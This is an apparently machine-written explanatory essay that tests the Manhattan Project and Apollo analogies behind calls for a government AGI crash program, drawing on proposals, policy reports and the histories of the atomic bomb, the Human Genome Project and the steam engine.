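# Manhattan Project and Apollo analogies for building AGI

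## The argument behind the calls for an AGI Manhattan Project

An "AGI Manhattan Project" is a proposed government program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that matches or exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive work. Its advocates model it on the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War, and often on the Apollo moon landings too. Both were crash programs, which spend far more than usual, under a deadline and central direction, to reach a technical goal sooner. People in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed the idea for years before it reached a wider public in 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might set up and secure such an effort. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons describes the broader comparison of AI with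 nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media.

### The two projects

The Manhattan Project began in 1942 to build a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei. General Leslie Groves of the US Army commanded the project, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the weapon's design. Much of the effort went into making the explosive. Engineers had to separate uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the far more abundant uranium-238, and manufacture plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. The Army built secret towns for the work and guarded them with its own police and counterintelligence units, according to the think tank CSIS in *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) puts the cost at $2 billion,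 or about $30 billion in 2019 prices. The project produced two types of working bomb in three years.

Apollo was NASA's program to land people on the moon. President John F. Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the country to a landing by the end of the decade, and two astronauts walked on the moon in July 1969. The program cost roughly $25 billion in the dollars of the time. At its peak, about 400,000 people worked on it, most of them for companies and universities under contract to NASA.

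### The AI terms

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, usually called models, that acquire their abilities through training rather than from rules a programmer writes. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication.

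Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data from an enormous collection of examples. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, and the model becomes more likely to act in the rewarded way. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check what it did.

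Definitions of AGI vary more than those of the other terms. Many writers also use "superintelligence" for AI much smarter than humans, and proposals for a state program often switch between the two terms.

### Who has asked for what

Such calls are older than the current generation of AI. In 2019 Martin and Halina cited Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Ron Brachman, who had directed research on cognitive systems at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Brachman thought a Manhattan Project would probably be necessary to build a system as competent as a three-year-old.

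Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of the idea in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter "The Project", he predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he describes his main claim as descriptive, not normative. He bases the forecast partly on the early history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible before most of his colleagues, who played down the idea until experiments changed their minds. Officials were even slower. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the new uranium committee gave Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with each jump in model capabilities convincing more scientists and then officials,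 until the government suddenly acts.

He imagines the leading AI companies merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the cloud computing providers and the government, perhaps on terms like those Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the Pentagon. The government would not have to nationalize anything. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and allied democracies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear work.

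Most of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the state involved concern control. He argues that startups cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a trained model, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence. Competing companies would also find it hard to slow down together if safety required it. Speed matters to him because of the race with China, and he expects the project to build a trillion-dollar cluster of AI chips in record time. But he is not confident that a government would run the project well, and he calls the project's competence perhaps the most important open question.

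Five months later, the idea gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, approved by all 12 commissioners, listed an AGI program first among its ten key recommendations. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These two descriptions are inconsistent, because a system that only matched human experts would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. *Two Loops*, a Commission research paper from March 2026, still cited the 2024 definition.

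The recommendation included two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX" rating to items that the AI industry needs. DX is the higher of the two priority ratings for US defense orders. A supplier that cannot fill both a DX order and an ordinary commercial order on time must fill the DX order first.

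Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that the United States had to get there first (*US-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025). He said the work would be done through contracts with AI companies, because the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also been contracts with industry. ThePrint reported that another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, gave faster permits for data centers as an example of what a public-private partnership could do. The recommendation includes nothing about what researchers might still need to discover.

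Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, has used grander language than others who draw these analogies, but he has asked for less. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. He was announcing support for nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI, as the Tennessee broadcaster WPLN reported in *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. In his official statement that day, in the department's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he called for more energy and praised cooperation between national laboratories and technology companies, but he gave no plan to build AGI. That November, in *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission'* (2025), he cited both the Manhattan Project and Apollo when he introduced the Genesis Mission, a program to apply AI to scientific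 research that also includes no plan to build AGI.

In October 2026, President Trump named four officials to lead the administration's newest AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, which will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It is not a crash program either. It has no budget or statutory authority, according to Alina Maria Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

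### The argument in four premises

These advocates want different things, and none of them sets out the reasoning step by step. The argument below is a reconstruction of the reasoning needed for the comparison to support a state program to build AGI.

1. The Manhattan Project and Apollo succeeded by scaling up science that researchers already understood.
2. Problems in that condition yield to money and a mandate.
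3. AGI is in that condition.
4. A state can supply what private firms cannot.

Conclusion: a state crash program would reach AGI sooner than private firms would on their own.

Premise 1 is a historical claim. Wright gave a version of it in *Secretary Chris Wright Delivers Welcome Remarks to DOE Staff*, when he described the Manhattan Project as three years in which a new physical phenomenon became "an incredibly complex machine". Testing the premise requires checking how much the scientists knew at the start and whether that knowledge explains the project's success.

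Premise 2 generalizes from only two successes, which are weak support for a rule. Other countries could read the same published physics in 1939 but did not build a bomb during the war. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2022) sets out scientific, engineering and political prerequisites in a report on the bomb's development, and gives many examples of nations that failed to meet them. Cases where governments spent heavily on problems whose science was not ready also bear on the premise, since they show whether the words "in that condition" matter.

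Most of the disagreement among AI researchers is about premise 3. Its supporters point out that models have improved fairly steadily as developers trained them on more compute, and Aschenbrenner extrapolates that trend to AGI and beyond. If he is right, the main remaining task is to build and run bigger clusters, which more money would speed up. If some necessary idea is missing, nobody can say how much money or time finding it would take. The premise could also hold for a system's capabilities but not for its alignment, in which case a crash program might produce a powerful system that its builders could not trust.

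Premise 4 concerns what the government would add, which could be money, secrecy, priority over scarce supplies and the power to pool resources that rival companies now hold separately. Epoch AI estimates in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* that pooling compute in one organization would by itself bring scaling forward by about a year. However, the historian Adam Tooze stresses in a 2026 column for the Chinese outlet Caixin that AI, unlike the bomb, began in the private sector, with the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising algorithms.

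People can reject this argument and still want a state project, since Aschenbrenner's worries about theft and command do not depend on the government being faster. Others might accept the first three premises but doubt the fourth because they think the companies already have the money and the talent. If they are right, AGI would arrive at about the same time with or without a national program. The conclusion is only about timing, so someone who accepts the whole argument might still think that sooner is worse.

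### Martin and Halina's objections

Martin and Halina's essay predates all three proposals above, but it is still a compact summary of what can go wrong with the comparison. It lists five differences between AI and the Manhattan Project and one similarity.

By 1942 the bomb's designers could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission, and Martin and Halina say the project needed very little new physics. They argue that nobody has a comparable understanding of intelligence, in animals or machines, which directly contradicts premise 3. They wrote this before the large language models of the 2020s, so whether their claim still holds depends on evidence they did not have.

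The bomb was also a tightly constrained problem. Once physicists knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode, the remaining questions were difficult but clear, and after the Trinity test of July 1945 everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. AI researchers have no similarly clear set of questions for AGI and do not agree on how they would recognize it. The Commission's two-part definition illustrates this difficulty. Narrower goals, such as beating the best human at a particular game, have clear tests, but Martin and Halina point out that these are many separate projects rather than a single program comparable to the bomb.

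Their other three differences concern the conditions that let the wartime government act as it did, and so bear on premise 4:

- **Talent.** Scientists fleeing Central Europe in the 1930s joined a rising generation of American physicists, and the war allowed the government to gather nearly all the relevant experts behind one goal. AI experts work for competing companies with commercial incentives, and many would object to secrecy and isolation in a remote government laboratory.
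- **Investment.** In 2019 no government's AI strategy came near the bomb's $30 billion, and Congress had canceled a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993 when its cost reached $12 billion. Private spending on AI has since overtaken this point.
- **Urgency.** The scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany, whose own bomb project turned out to be nowhere near a weapon. Martin and Halina saw no fear of that order around AI. The Commission's recommendation rests on one, with China in Germany's place.

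Martin and Halina would rather compare AI with the electrical grid, which began in the private sector, spread piecemeal amid disputes over who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

The similarity that Martin and Halina do accept is uncomfortable for anyone who cites the Manhattan Project as a success. Its scientists built the weapon and then had little say over its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of them at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily, and foresaw an arms race and the difficulty of international control. The government dropped two bombs on Japanese cities that August. Martin and Halina expect the people who build advanced AI to have no more influence over what states do with it.

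## How to tell an engineering target from an open research problem

Premise 2 holds that money and a mandate will solve a problem once researchers understand the science behind it. Testing this premise requires a way to recognize such problems before anyone spends the money, because the science behind any successful project seems in hindsight to have been ready.

A goal is an engineering target when researchers understand the underlying principles well enough to list the remaining work, divide it up and estimate its cost. It is an open research problem when at least one necessary idea is missing, so nobody can list the remaining steps. Difficulty and expense do not distinguish the two. A tunnel under a strait may take twenty years and lose its investors' money, but its engineers can write the work plan at the start. Researchers might find a drug for a disease of unknown cause next month,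 even though nobody could have scheduled the discovery.

### Four things a project may or may not know

"Known science" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a project can have some without the others. One is whether the goal is possible. A calculation, a small experiment, or an example in nature can settle that. Long before anyone built an airplane, birds were evidence that heavy bodies could fly. The human brain is similar evidence that general intelligence can exist in a physical system, although it leaves open whether any particular way of building such a system will work.

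A project also needs a definition of success. This was easy for flight, where a person had to take off, stay up and land, but it is harder for much of public policy. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science developed to handle. They argued that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good to measure a solution against.

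Someone can have a clear test of success and still not know which sub-problems remain. Leonardo da Vinci could have said what flying meant, but he could not have listed what it would take, as the Wright brothers could before they flew: wings with enough lift, a light engine and a means of control.

A final question is how much closer the goal comes with each extra dollar, worker or machine, a relation economists call a production function. The atomic bomb's planners had a poor estimate of theirs. They expected to spend about $148 million from 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion by 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), by Deborah Stine. The standard example of an engineering target therefore cost about fifteen times its first estimate. It survived because leaders in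 Congress gave the War Department nearly unlimited funding in February 1944, while knowing almost nothing about the project.

A sponsor who is rich and determined enough can therefore tolerate a bad cost estimate. A missing list of sub-problems is worse, because even a sponsor with an unlimited budget has to pay specific people to do specific work. Without an agreed test of success, a program can spend its whole budget without settling whether it worked.

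### Surface area and the runway

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas applied this kind of reasoning to AGI, asking how anyone could tell that it had come within reach of a Manhattan Project. Levin was then in Cambridge's politics department and Maas in Copenhagen's law faculty.

Their central idea is a problem's surface area, meaning how far it can be divided into well-defined parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with little surface area needs a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the one before, so hiring thousands of PhDs will not speed up the work much.

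Levin and Maas describe the idea informally, but it can be quantified with Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to be done in sequence and *N* equal teams split the rest. The whole job then goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*) times as fast as it would with one team. If half the work is sequential, a hundred teams are not quite twice as fast as one, and a thousand are hardly better. If only 1% is sequential, a hundred teams are about fifty times as fast. Even this is too optimistic for an open research problem, because the formula assumes that somebody knows what the tasks are.

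The runway is the period in which a problem's surface area is large enough for a crash program to solve it within a few years. Levin and Maas call such a program a runway sprint. It would shorten a path of a decade or more to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or at most eight, as with Apollo. Each project took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which they convert to roughly $80 billion a year in the US economy of 2020. By comparison, they put the international fusion reactor ITER at just under $2 billion a year. They assumed that only a few of the richest states, and not the private sector, could run a sprint on this scale.

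Timing matters more than the budget in their main example. They argue that the US government could have spent 4% or even 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet split a uranium nucleus, so nobody could have broken the job into isotope separation, metallurgy and the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core, and officials would not have known what to fund. More laboratories might well have found fission sooner, but no government could have planned its discovery.

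Levin and Maas describe three possible relations between AGI and a runway:

- The field is still approaching it. Basic research has to supply some missing ideas, perhaps elementary operations of human thought that nobody has yet identified, before a sprint could work. They considered this the most likely case in 2020.
- The field is already on it. The key ideas exist, and reaching AGI means adding orders of magnitude more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), data and compute to systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. Governments have either missed the opportunity or started in secret.
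- There is no runway. Researchers make ordinary progress without ever seeing a clear route, until one cheap discovery turns existing systems into AGI. A crash program would never have had much to do.

They thought a future without a runway would be quite surprising, because the most comparable precedents all ended in large-scale engineering. They listed the bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project, the LIGO gravitational-wave detector and the Large Hadron Collider. This is weak evidence, because a list of completed megaprojects leaves out problems that a few people solved cheaply, such as the structure of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick worked that out in 1953 with metal models and other people's X-ray data, and no government could usefully have spent a hundred times as much on it.

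To judge whether the runway has arrived, Levin and Maas propose watching six signals:

- Roadmapped sub-problems: researchers can name a set of problems whose separate solutions would add up to AGI. This requires a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the moon.
- A production function: researchers can estimate from experiments how performance grows with training time, data, compute and other things money buys.
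- Capital intensity: progress depends more on equipment than on discoveries. Twice the money buys roughly twice the hardware, but twice as many researchers do not make twice as many theoretical advances.
- Parallelism: there are several ways around each likely bottleneck, and separate teams can try them at the same time.
- Feedback speed: developers find out quickly whether an approach works. A robot that has to learn in real time in the physical world slows everyone down, whatever the budget.
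- Behavior of key actors: laboratories suddenly seek and attract far more money, or governments turn secretive and nationalistic about AI research.

They give no thresholds for the criteria and no weights for combining them. They admit the criteria are vague and say that if anyone could make them fully concrete, the distance to the runway would already be clear.

The signals can also conflict. The hypothesis that scaling is enough requires a production function that holds all the way to AGI, but it requires hardly any list of scientific sub-problems. If that function is reliable, the missing list matters little, because the plan is simply to buy more inputs. If the function holds only over the range already measured, researchers may be confident about the next step without knowing how many steps remain.

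The behavior of laboratories and governments is the least direct signal. Insiders know things that outsiders do not, but they can be wrong and can copy one another. Levin and Maas accept that states may sprint too early, and suggest that the possibility would still be worth taking seriously if nine attempts were premature and the tenth succeeded. That is reasonable for someone monitoring a danger, but poor advice for anyone who has to fund all ten programs.

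Levin and Maas nevertheless judged AI in 2020 mostly by how researchers, companies and governments were behaving. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher described AGI as fully theorized. No AI laboratory had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, spread over several years, came closest. There were also no credible rumors of a secret American or Chinese project. Levin and Maas inferred that the field had probably not reached the runway, though they allowed that everyone might be overlooking it. The inference would need to be revisited if this behavior changed.

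### A clear goal and a customer

Premise 2 has a problem even where the science is already known. The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the 1973 oil embargo. Politicians had also cited the two projects as models for that kind of effort.

| Program | Total, billions of 2008 dollars | Average per year, billions | Peak share of GDP |
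|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 22 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 98 | 7 | 0.4% |
| Energy research at its peak, 1975–80 | 40 | 7 | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.1% |

In its best-funded years, energy research received as much per year as Apollo did on average, and more than the Manhattan Project did. Yet people generally regard it as less successful than either. Stine compares the three on funding, perceived threat, and two other criteria that explain the difference better.

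One sign of an engineering target is a clear goal. The bomb and the moon landing were each a single outcome that everyone would recognize. Energy research, by contrast, had to deliver a variety of fuels and technologies, make them commercially viable and protect the environment, and these aims sometimes conflicted.

The other criterion is the customer. The government was the only buyer of the bomb and the moon rocket, and it cared little about price. New energy technology had to compete with oil because its buyers would be private companies and households. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, for example, was a federal body that supported plants too risky for industry. Chemists had known for decades how to make liquid fuel from coal, but the program ended in 1986 after oil prices fell, environmental objections and administrative trouble mounted, and the Reagan administration withheld its support.

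The comparison does not isolate the effect of these criteria, because the energy programs received a much smaller share of GDP and spread it over many technologies. But it still shows that premise 2 is too broad. A well-funded program based on understood science is likely to succeed when its sponsor wants one definite thing and will accept almost any price. If the product must also be cheap, safe or popular, the program can fail even if engineers solve the technical problem.

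In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked why the United States could put a man on the moon but not fix the poverty of its inner cities. Part of his answer was that the people involved did not agree on what the problem was. Economists, policy experts and engineers each saw it in their own terms and challenged the others' accounts. NASA's engineers had plenty of disputes, but they agreed that the moon was the destination. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts medicine, which has learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill, with schooling, where Nelson saw little progress in how people teach children.

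Agreement on the goal would not have been enough, though. Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, concludes that some fields advance much faster than others mainly because their underlying science is stronger. Good theory helps inventors identify promising paths and run cheap tests, using wind tunnels for aircraft or pilot plants for chemicals, instead of building everything at full size. Where understanding is weak, he calls spending on better practice "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money".

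Nelson argues that fields tend to develop a strong science when they can run controlled, repeatable experiments on their own technology, which reverses the usual view that the science comes first. Teaching is hard to study this way because nobody can specify exactly what a teacher did, the other children in the room affect the result, and lasting effects may take years to appear. For the same reasons, a method that works in a laboratory school often fails elsewhere. Funding research first is therefore not a quick remedy. Nelson warns that a useful science may take a long time to develop, and that people may have to change the practice itself before anyone can study it properly.

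Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later turned the argument into advice for governments in a 2008 *Nature* article, summarized in ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They expect research money to solve a problem quickly when a technology already embodies most of the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution, when nearly everyone can agree whether it worked, and when researchers are improving a standardized core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three conditions, while methods of teaching children to read meet none of them well.

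### The Human Genome Project

The common description of the Human Genome Project as a known method that needed only scaling up is about half right. By the mid-1980s, biologists could read the order of nucleotides, the four chemical units that make up DNA. Nothing suggested that the human genome, at about 3 billion nucleotides, was different in kind from the short stretches they had already read. A complete sequence would be easy to recognize, and laboratories could divide the work by chromosome.

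The main obstacles to sequencing the human genome were speed and cost. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated it would take 100 years, which would have been about right with 1985 technology. It took about 15 years. Opponents also argued that the project would take money from smaller research grants and that most of the sequence would be useless.

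The National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988) supported a human genome project but advised against starting to sequence the whole genome yet. The longest continuous stretch anyone had then read was between 100,000 and 200,000 nucleotides, so the full genome was at least 15,000 times longer. The report said that the necessary capabilities did not exist but that "the broad outlines of how they could be developed are clear". It recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, with much of the early money going to competing groups that would try to improve the methods five- to tenfold at a time. It opposed creating one or a few large sequencing centers until the technology was better.

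The government broadly followed this order, but more slowly than the committee had asked. US funding was $28 million in 1988 and did not pass $200 million a year until 1995, according to the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*. Large-scale sequencing of human DNA began as a trial in 1996. Six centers received $60 million over three years and expected to read about 3% of the genome in the first two, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). In 1998 the project still needed another two- to threefold improvement in sequencing, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

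The consortium declared the work complete in April 2003, two and a half years early and for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, less than the $3 billion that Congress had expected (NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003)). The finished sequence was 99.99% accurate, although Bruce Alberts, who had chaired the 1988 committee, recalled that its members had not been sure 99.9% was possible.

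The project began with tools that were not good enough and a credible way to improve them. Money helped mostly by funding better methods before it funded large-scale sequencing. Spending the whole budget on the machines of 1988 would have been a waste. A private firm, Applied Biosystems, built the automated sequencers that produced most of the data, and Issues in Science and Technology credits competition from another, Celera, with an earlier finish. The drop from 100 years to 15 therefore reflects better technology, and government money accounts for only part of it.

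It also helped that the definition of success covered only the part of the genome that was an engineering target. "Finished" meant highly accurate and continuous except where existing technology could not read the DNA reliably. The consortium met that standard with fewer than 400 such gaps left in the gene-containing regions. NHGRI said that closing them would take individual research projects and new technologies, not more industrial-scale sequencing.

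### Steam engines and working craft without theory

The steam engine fits neither definition well. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. In 1765, James Watt conceived his separate condenser, which saved a great deal of fuel by keeping the main cylinder hot. Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson established modern thermodynamics only around 1850. For more than a century, engineers built and improved steam engines without knowing the laws that governed their efficiency.

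The builders of Newcomen's steam engine understood some of the physics behind it. They knew that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, so that air pressure can push a piston down. They also knew that the engine worked, and they had a good measure of success in the amount of water it raised for a given amount of coal. They could also run experiments, as the engineer John Smeaton did when he changed one feature of a test engine at a time and tabulated the results.

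Eighteenth-century engineers did not know how much better steam engines could get. In modern terms, no engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work than 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h is the absolute temperature of the heat source and *T*c that of the place where waste heat goes. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is about 26%. An engineer of the time could plan a slightly better engine with some confidence, but could not have said whether one ten times better was difficult or impossible. Whether improving the engine was an engineering target or an open research problem therefore depended on the size of the improvement sought.

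Medicine has similar cases. Nelson points out that citrus juice prevented scurvy, and aspirin relieved headaches, before anyone knew why. Both treatments used a specific substance, and other people could repeat them and see the result. The first vaccine also came from trial and folk wisdom. In a separate paper on medicine, Nelson describes basic research as only one source of better treatment, along with better instruments and learning from practice.

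This kind of craft can fail when circumstances change. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which have much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out on its Arctic expedition of 1875. Vitamins had not yet been discovered, so nobody knew which property of the fruit had to stay the same.

Money can speed up craft by paying for more trials. Suppose one design change in twenty is an improvement and each takes a year to build and test. A single workshop would wait twenty years, on average, for its next improvement. Twenty workshops trying different designs would wait about a year and a half, so progress would be about thirteen times faster for twenty times the money. A hundred workshops would wait about a year, and adding more would gain almost nothing, because each round of designs has to build on the results of the last. Faster tests would raise that limit,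 and so would a theory that ruled out bad designs in advance.

No government ran a crash program on steam engines, so there is no measured speed-up to compare with these invented numbers. Watt's career suggests that money would have sped up some steps more than others. He thought of the separate condenser in 1765, but the first commercial engines to use it did not run until 1776, partly because he was short of capital and partly because ironworkers could not yet bore a large cylinder accurately. A rich sponsor could probably have cut several years from that delay. Watt had the idea after he was asked to repair a university's model of a Newcomen engine, half a century after the first Newcomen engine. More people experimenting on engines might have found it earlier, but nobody could have predicted when. The time needed to reach a goal many such improvements away depends on how many rounds of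 trial remain, which nobody can count without a theory.

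## What the Manhattan Project knew and what it had to discover

According to premise 1, the Manhattan Project scaled up science that researchers already understood. This is close to true of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but much less true of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In July 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had to abandon their first plutonium design because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the samples they had tested earlier. By then the government had spent about 40% of the project's eventual cost.

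### What physicists knew by the end of 1942

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, the uncharged particles in an atom's nucleus, could split uranium nuclei into two roughly equal pieces. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that each split released an enormous amount of energy. Physicists soon learned that each split also freed two or three neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. By March 1940 American teams had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, but not the abundant uranium-238 (Gosling 1999, *The Manhattan Project*).

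A bomb needs fast neutrons, because a slow chain reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test whether it would sustain a fast reaction, so physicists had to calculate. The most important quantity was the critical mass, the smallest amount in which a chain reaction keeps going. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface.

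In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, estimated that the critical mass of uranium-235 was 0.6 kg. The right figure for a bare sphere is 46 kg, as the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick notes in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021). Frisch and Peierls were wrong mainly because they used a value about eight times too large for the fission cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron that could split it.

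By 1943 physicists were calculating the critical radius of a bare sphere with a formula that fits on one line:

*r* = (π/√3) × *f* / (*n* √[(*ν* − 1) *σ*F *σ*T])

In this formula *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimeter, *ν* the average number of neutrons released per fission, and *σ*F the fission cross section. The transport cross section, *σ*T, measures how often collisions of any kind absorb a neutron or deflect it. The factor *f* equals 1 / [1 + 0.9(*ν* − 1)*σ*F/*σ*T] and corrects for the long distances neutrons travel relative to the size of the sphere. With modern inputs the formula gives 55 kg for uranium-235, about 20% above the best computer simulation. The theory was therefore good, and the measurements were the main source of error. Because mass grows with the cube of the radius, overestimating the fission cross section by 25% makes the calculated mass about 40% too small.

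A British committee code-named MAUD had better measurements by the summer of 1941. Its members thought the critical mass was most likely 9 kg, with a pessimistic estimate of 43 kg, and they judged a uranium bomb feasible. That November, an American committee put the critical mass between 2 and 100 kg. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron and a leading member of MAUD, told visiting Americans there was a 99% chance that pure uranium-235 would react explosively.

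Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt in October 1941 and stressed how uncertain the situation was, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Roosevelt told him to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development. By the attack on Pearl Harbor two months later, American funding for fission and isotope separation had reached only $300,000, as Cameron Reed reports in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (2017). Small groups had done most of the work of showing that a bomb was feasible before the crash program existed.

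In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to review the evidence. Hawkins, Truslow and Smith write in *Manhattan District History* (1961), the official history of Los Alamos, that the group found no large gaps in the picture. The group also realized that the bomb would still take a major scientific and technical effort.

That December, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a reactor fueled with natural uranium. The reaction relied on slow neutrons, so it did not prove that a bomb would explode. But it did provide a way to make a second bomb fuel, plutonium-239. Some of the uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which chemists can extract because it is a different element from uranium.

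### What nobody had measured

When Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, its scientists still had no complete experimental proof that a bomb was possible. *Technical Review to August 1944*, a later chapter of the official history, lists three ways in which nature might yet have ruled out an efficient explosion, though its author considered this extremely unlikely:

- Physicists had measured how many neutrons uranium-235 releases when a slow neutron splits it, but not when a fast one does.
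- The neutrons might emerge too late. A bomb's core flies apart within about a millionth of a second, and experiments at Cornell had excluded only delays longer than ten millionths.
- Nobody had counted the neutrons from plutonium at all. Researchers had seen only the fragments of its split nuclei.

In July 1943, working with an almost invisible speck of plutonium, physicists found that it released slightly more neutrons per fission than uranium-235 did. This justified the government's earlier decision to build a huge plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. The delay between fission and the release of neutrons turned out to be negligible. Nobody checked the number of neutrons per fission for fast neutrons until 1944, when it matched the value for slow neutrons.

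Physicists had only rough values, or none, for many other quantities, including how readily uranium and plutonium nuclei absorb or scatter neutrons and how well various materials would reflect escaping neutrons back into the core. Chadwick finds that errors in the nuclear data often exceeded 25–50% at the start of the project and were often below 5–10% by 1945. Some of the early errors cancelled. In April 1943, for example, Oppenheimer put the critical mass of uranium-235 at 60 kg, using a fission cross section that was too high and a number of neutrons released per fission that was too low. He also seems to have made an arithmetic error, since his own inputs give 77 kg.

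To answer such questions, the scientists had to measure each quantity separately, often on tiny samples, and use theory to predict how the whole weapon would behave. They had too little fissile material to rely on test explosions, since each would consume at least one critical mass, which limited them to one or two at most. Theorists also had to show by calculation that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.

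Plutonium was the hardest material to plan for, since chemists had discovered it only in December 1940. In 1942 the largest purified sample weighed two millionths of a gram. Metallurgists in Chicago worked hard to make the first measurement of the metal's density from a few millionths of a gram, because the bomb's designers could not wait for a larger piece.

### The plutonium crisis

Los Alamos at first planned to use a gun for both fuels. Inside the bomb, a conventional explosive would shoot one piece of fuel down a barrel into another. Neither piece could sustain a chain reaction alone, but together they would exceed the critical mass. Gun assembly looked simpler and far more certain than the alternatives, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

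A stray neutron could start a chain reaction after the bomb's pieces had begun to meet but before they were fully together. The bomb would then blow itself apart with much less than its intended force. Physicists call this predetonation. Designers could reduce the risk by bringing the pieces together faster or by removing sources of neutrons.

The Manhattan Project's scientists knew from the start that plutonium would be harder to use than uranium. Plutonium gives off many alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of light elements, so chemists had to keep some impurities below one part per million. The plutonium gun also had to fire at about 3,000 feet (900 meters) per second, close to the limit of standard gun design, while 2,000 feet (600 meters) per second was enough for uranium.

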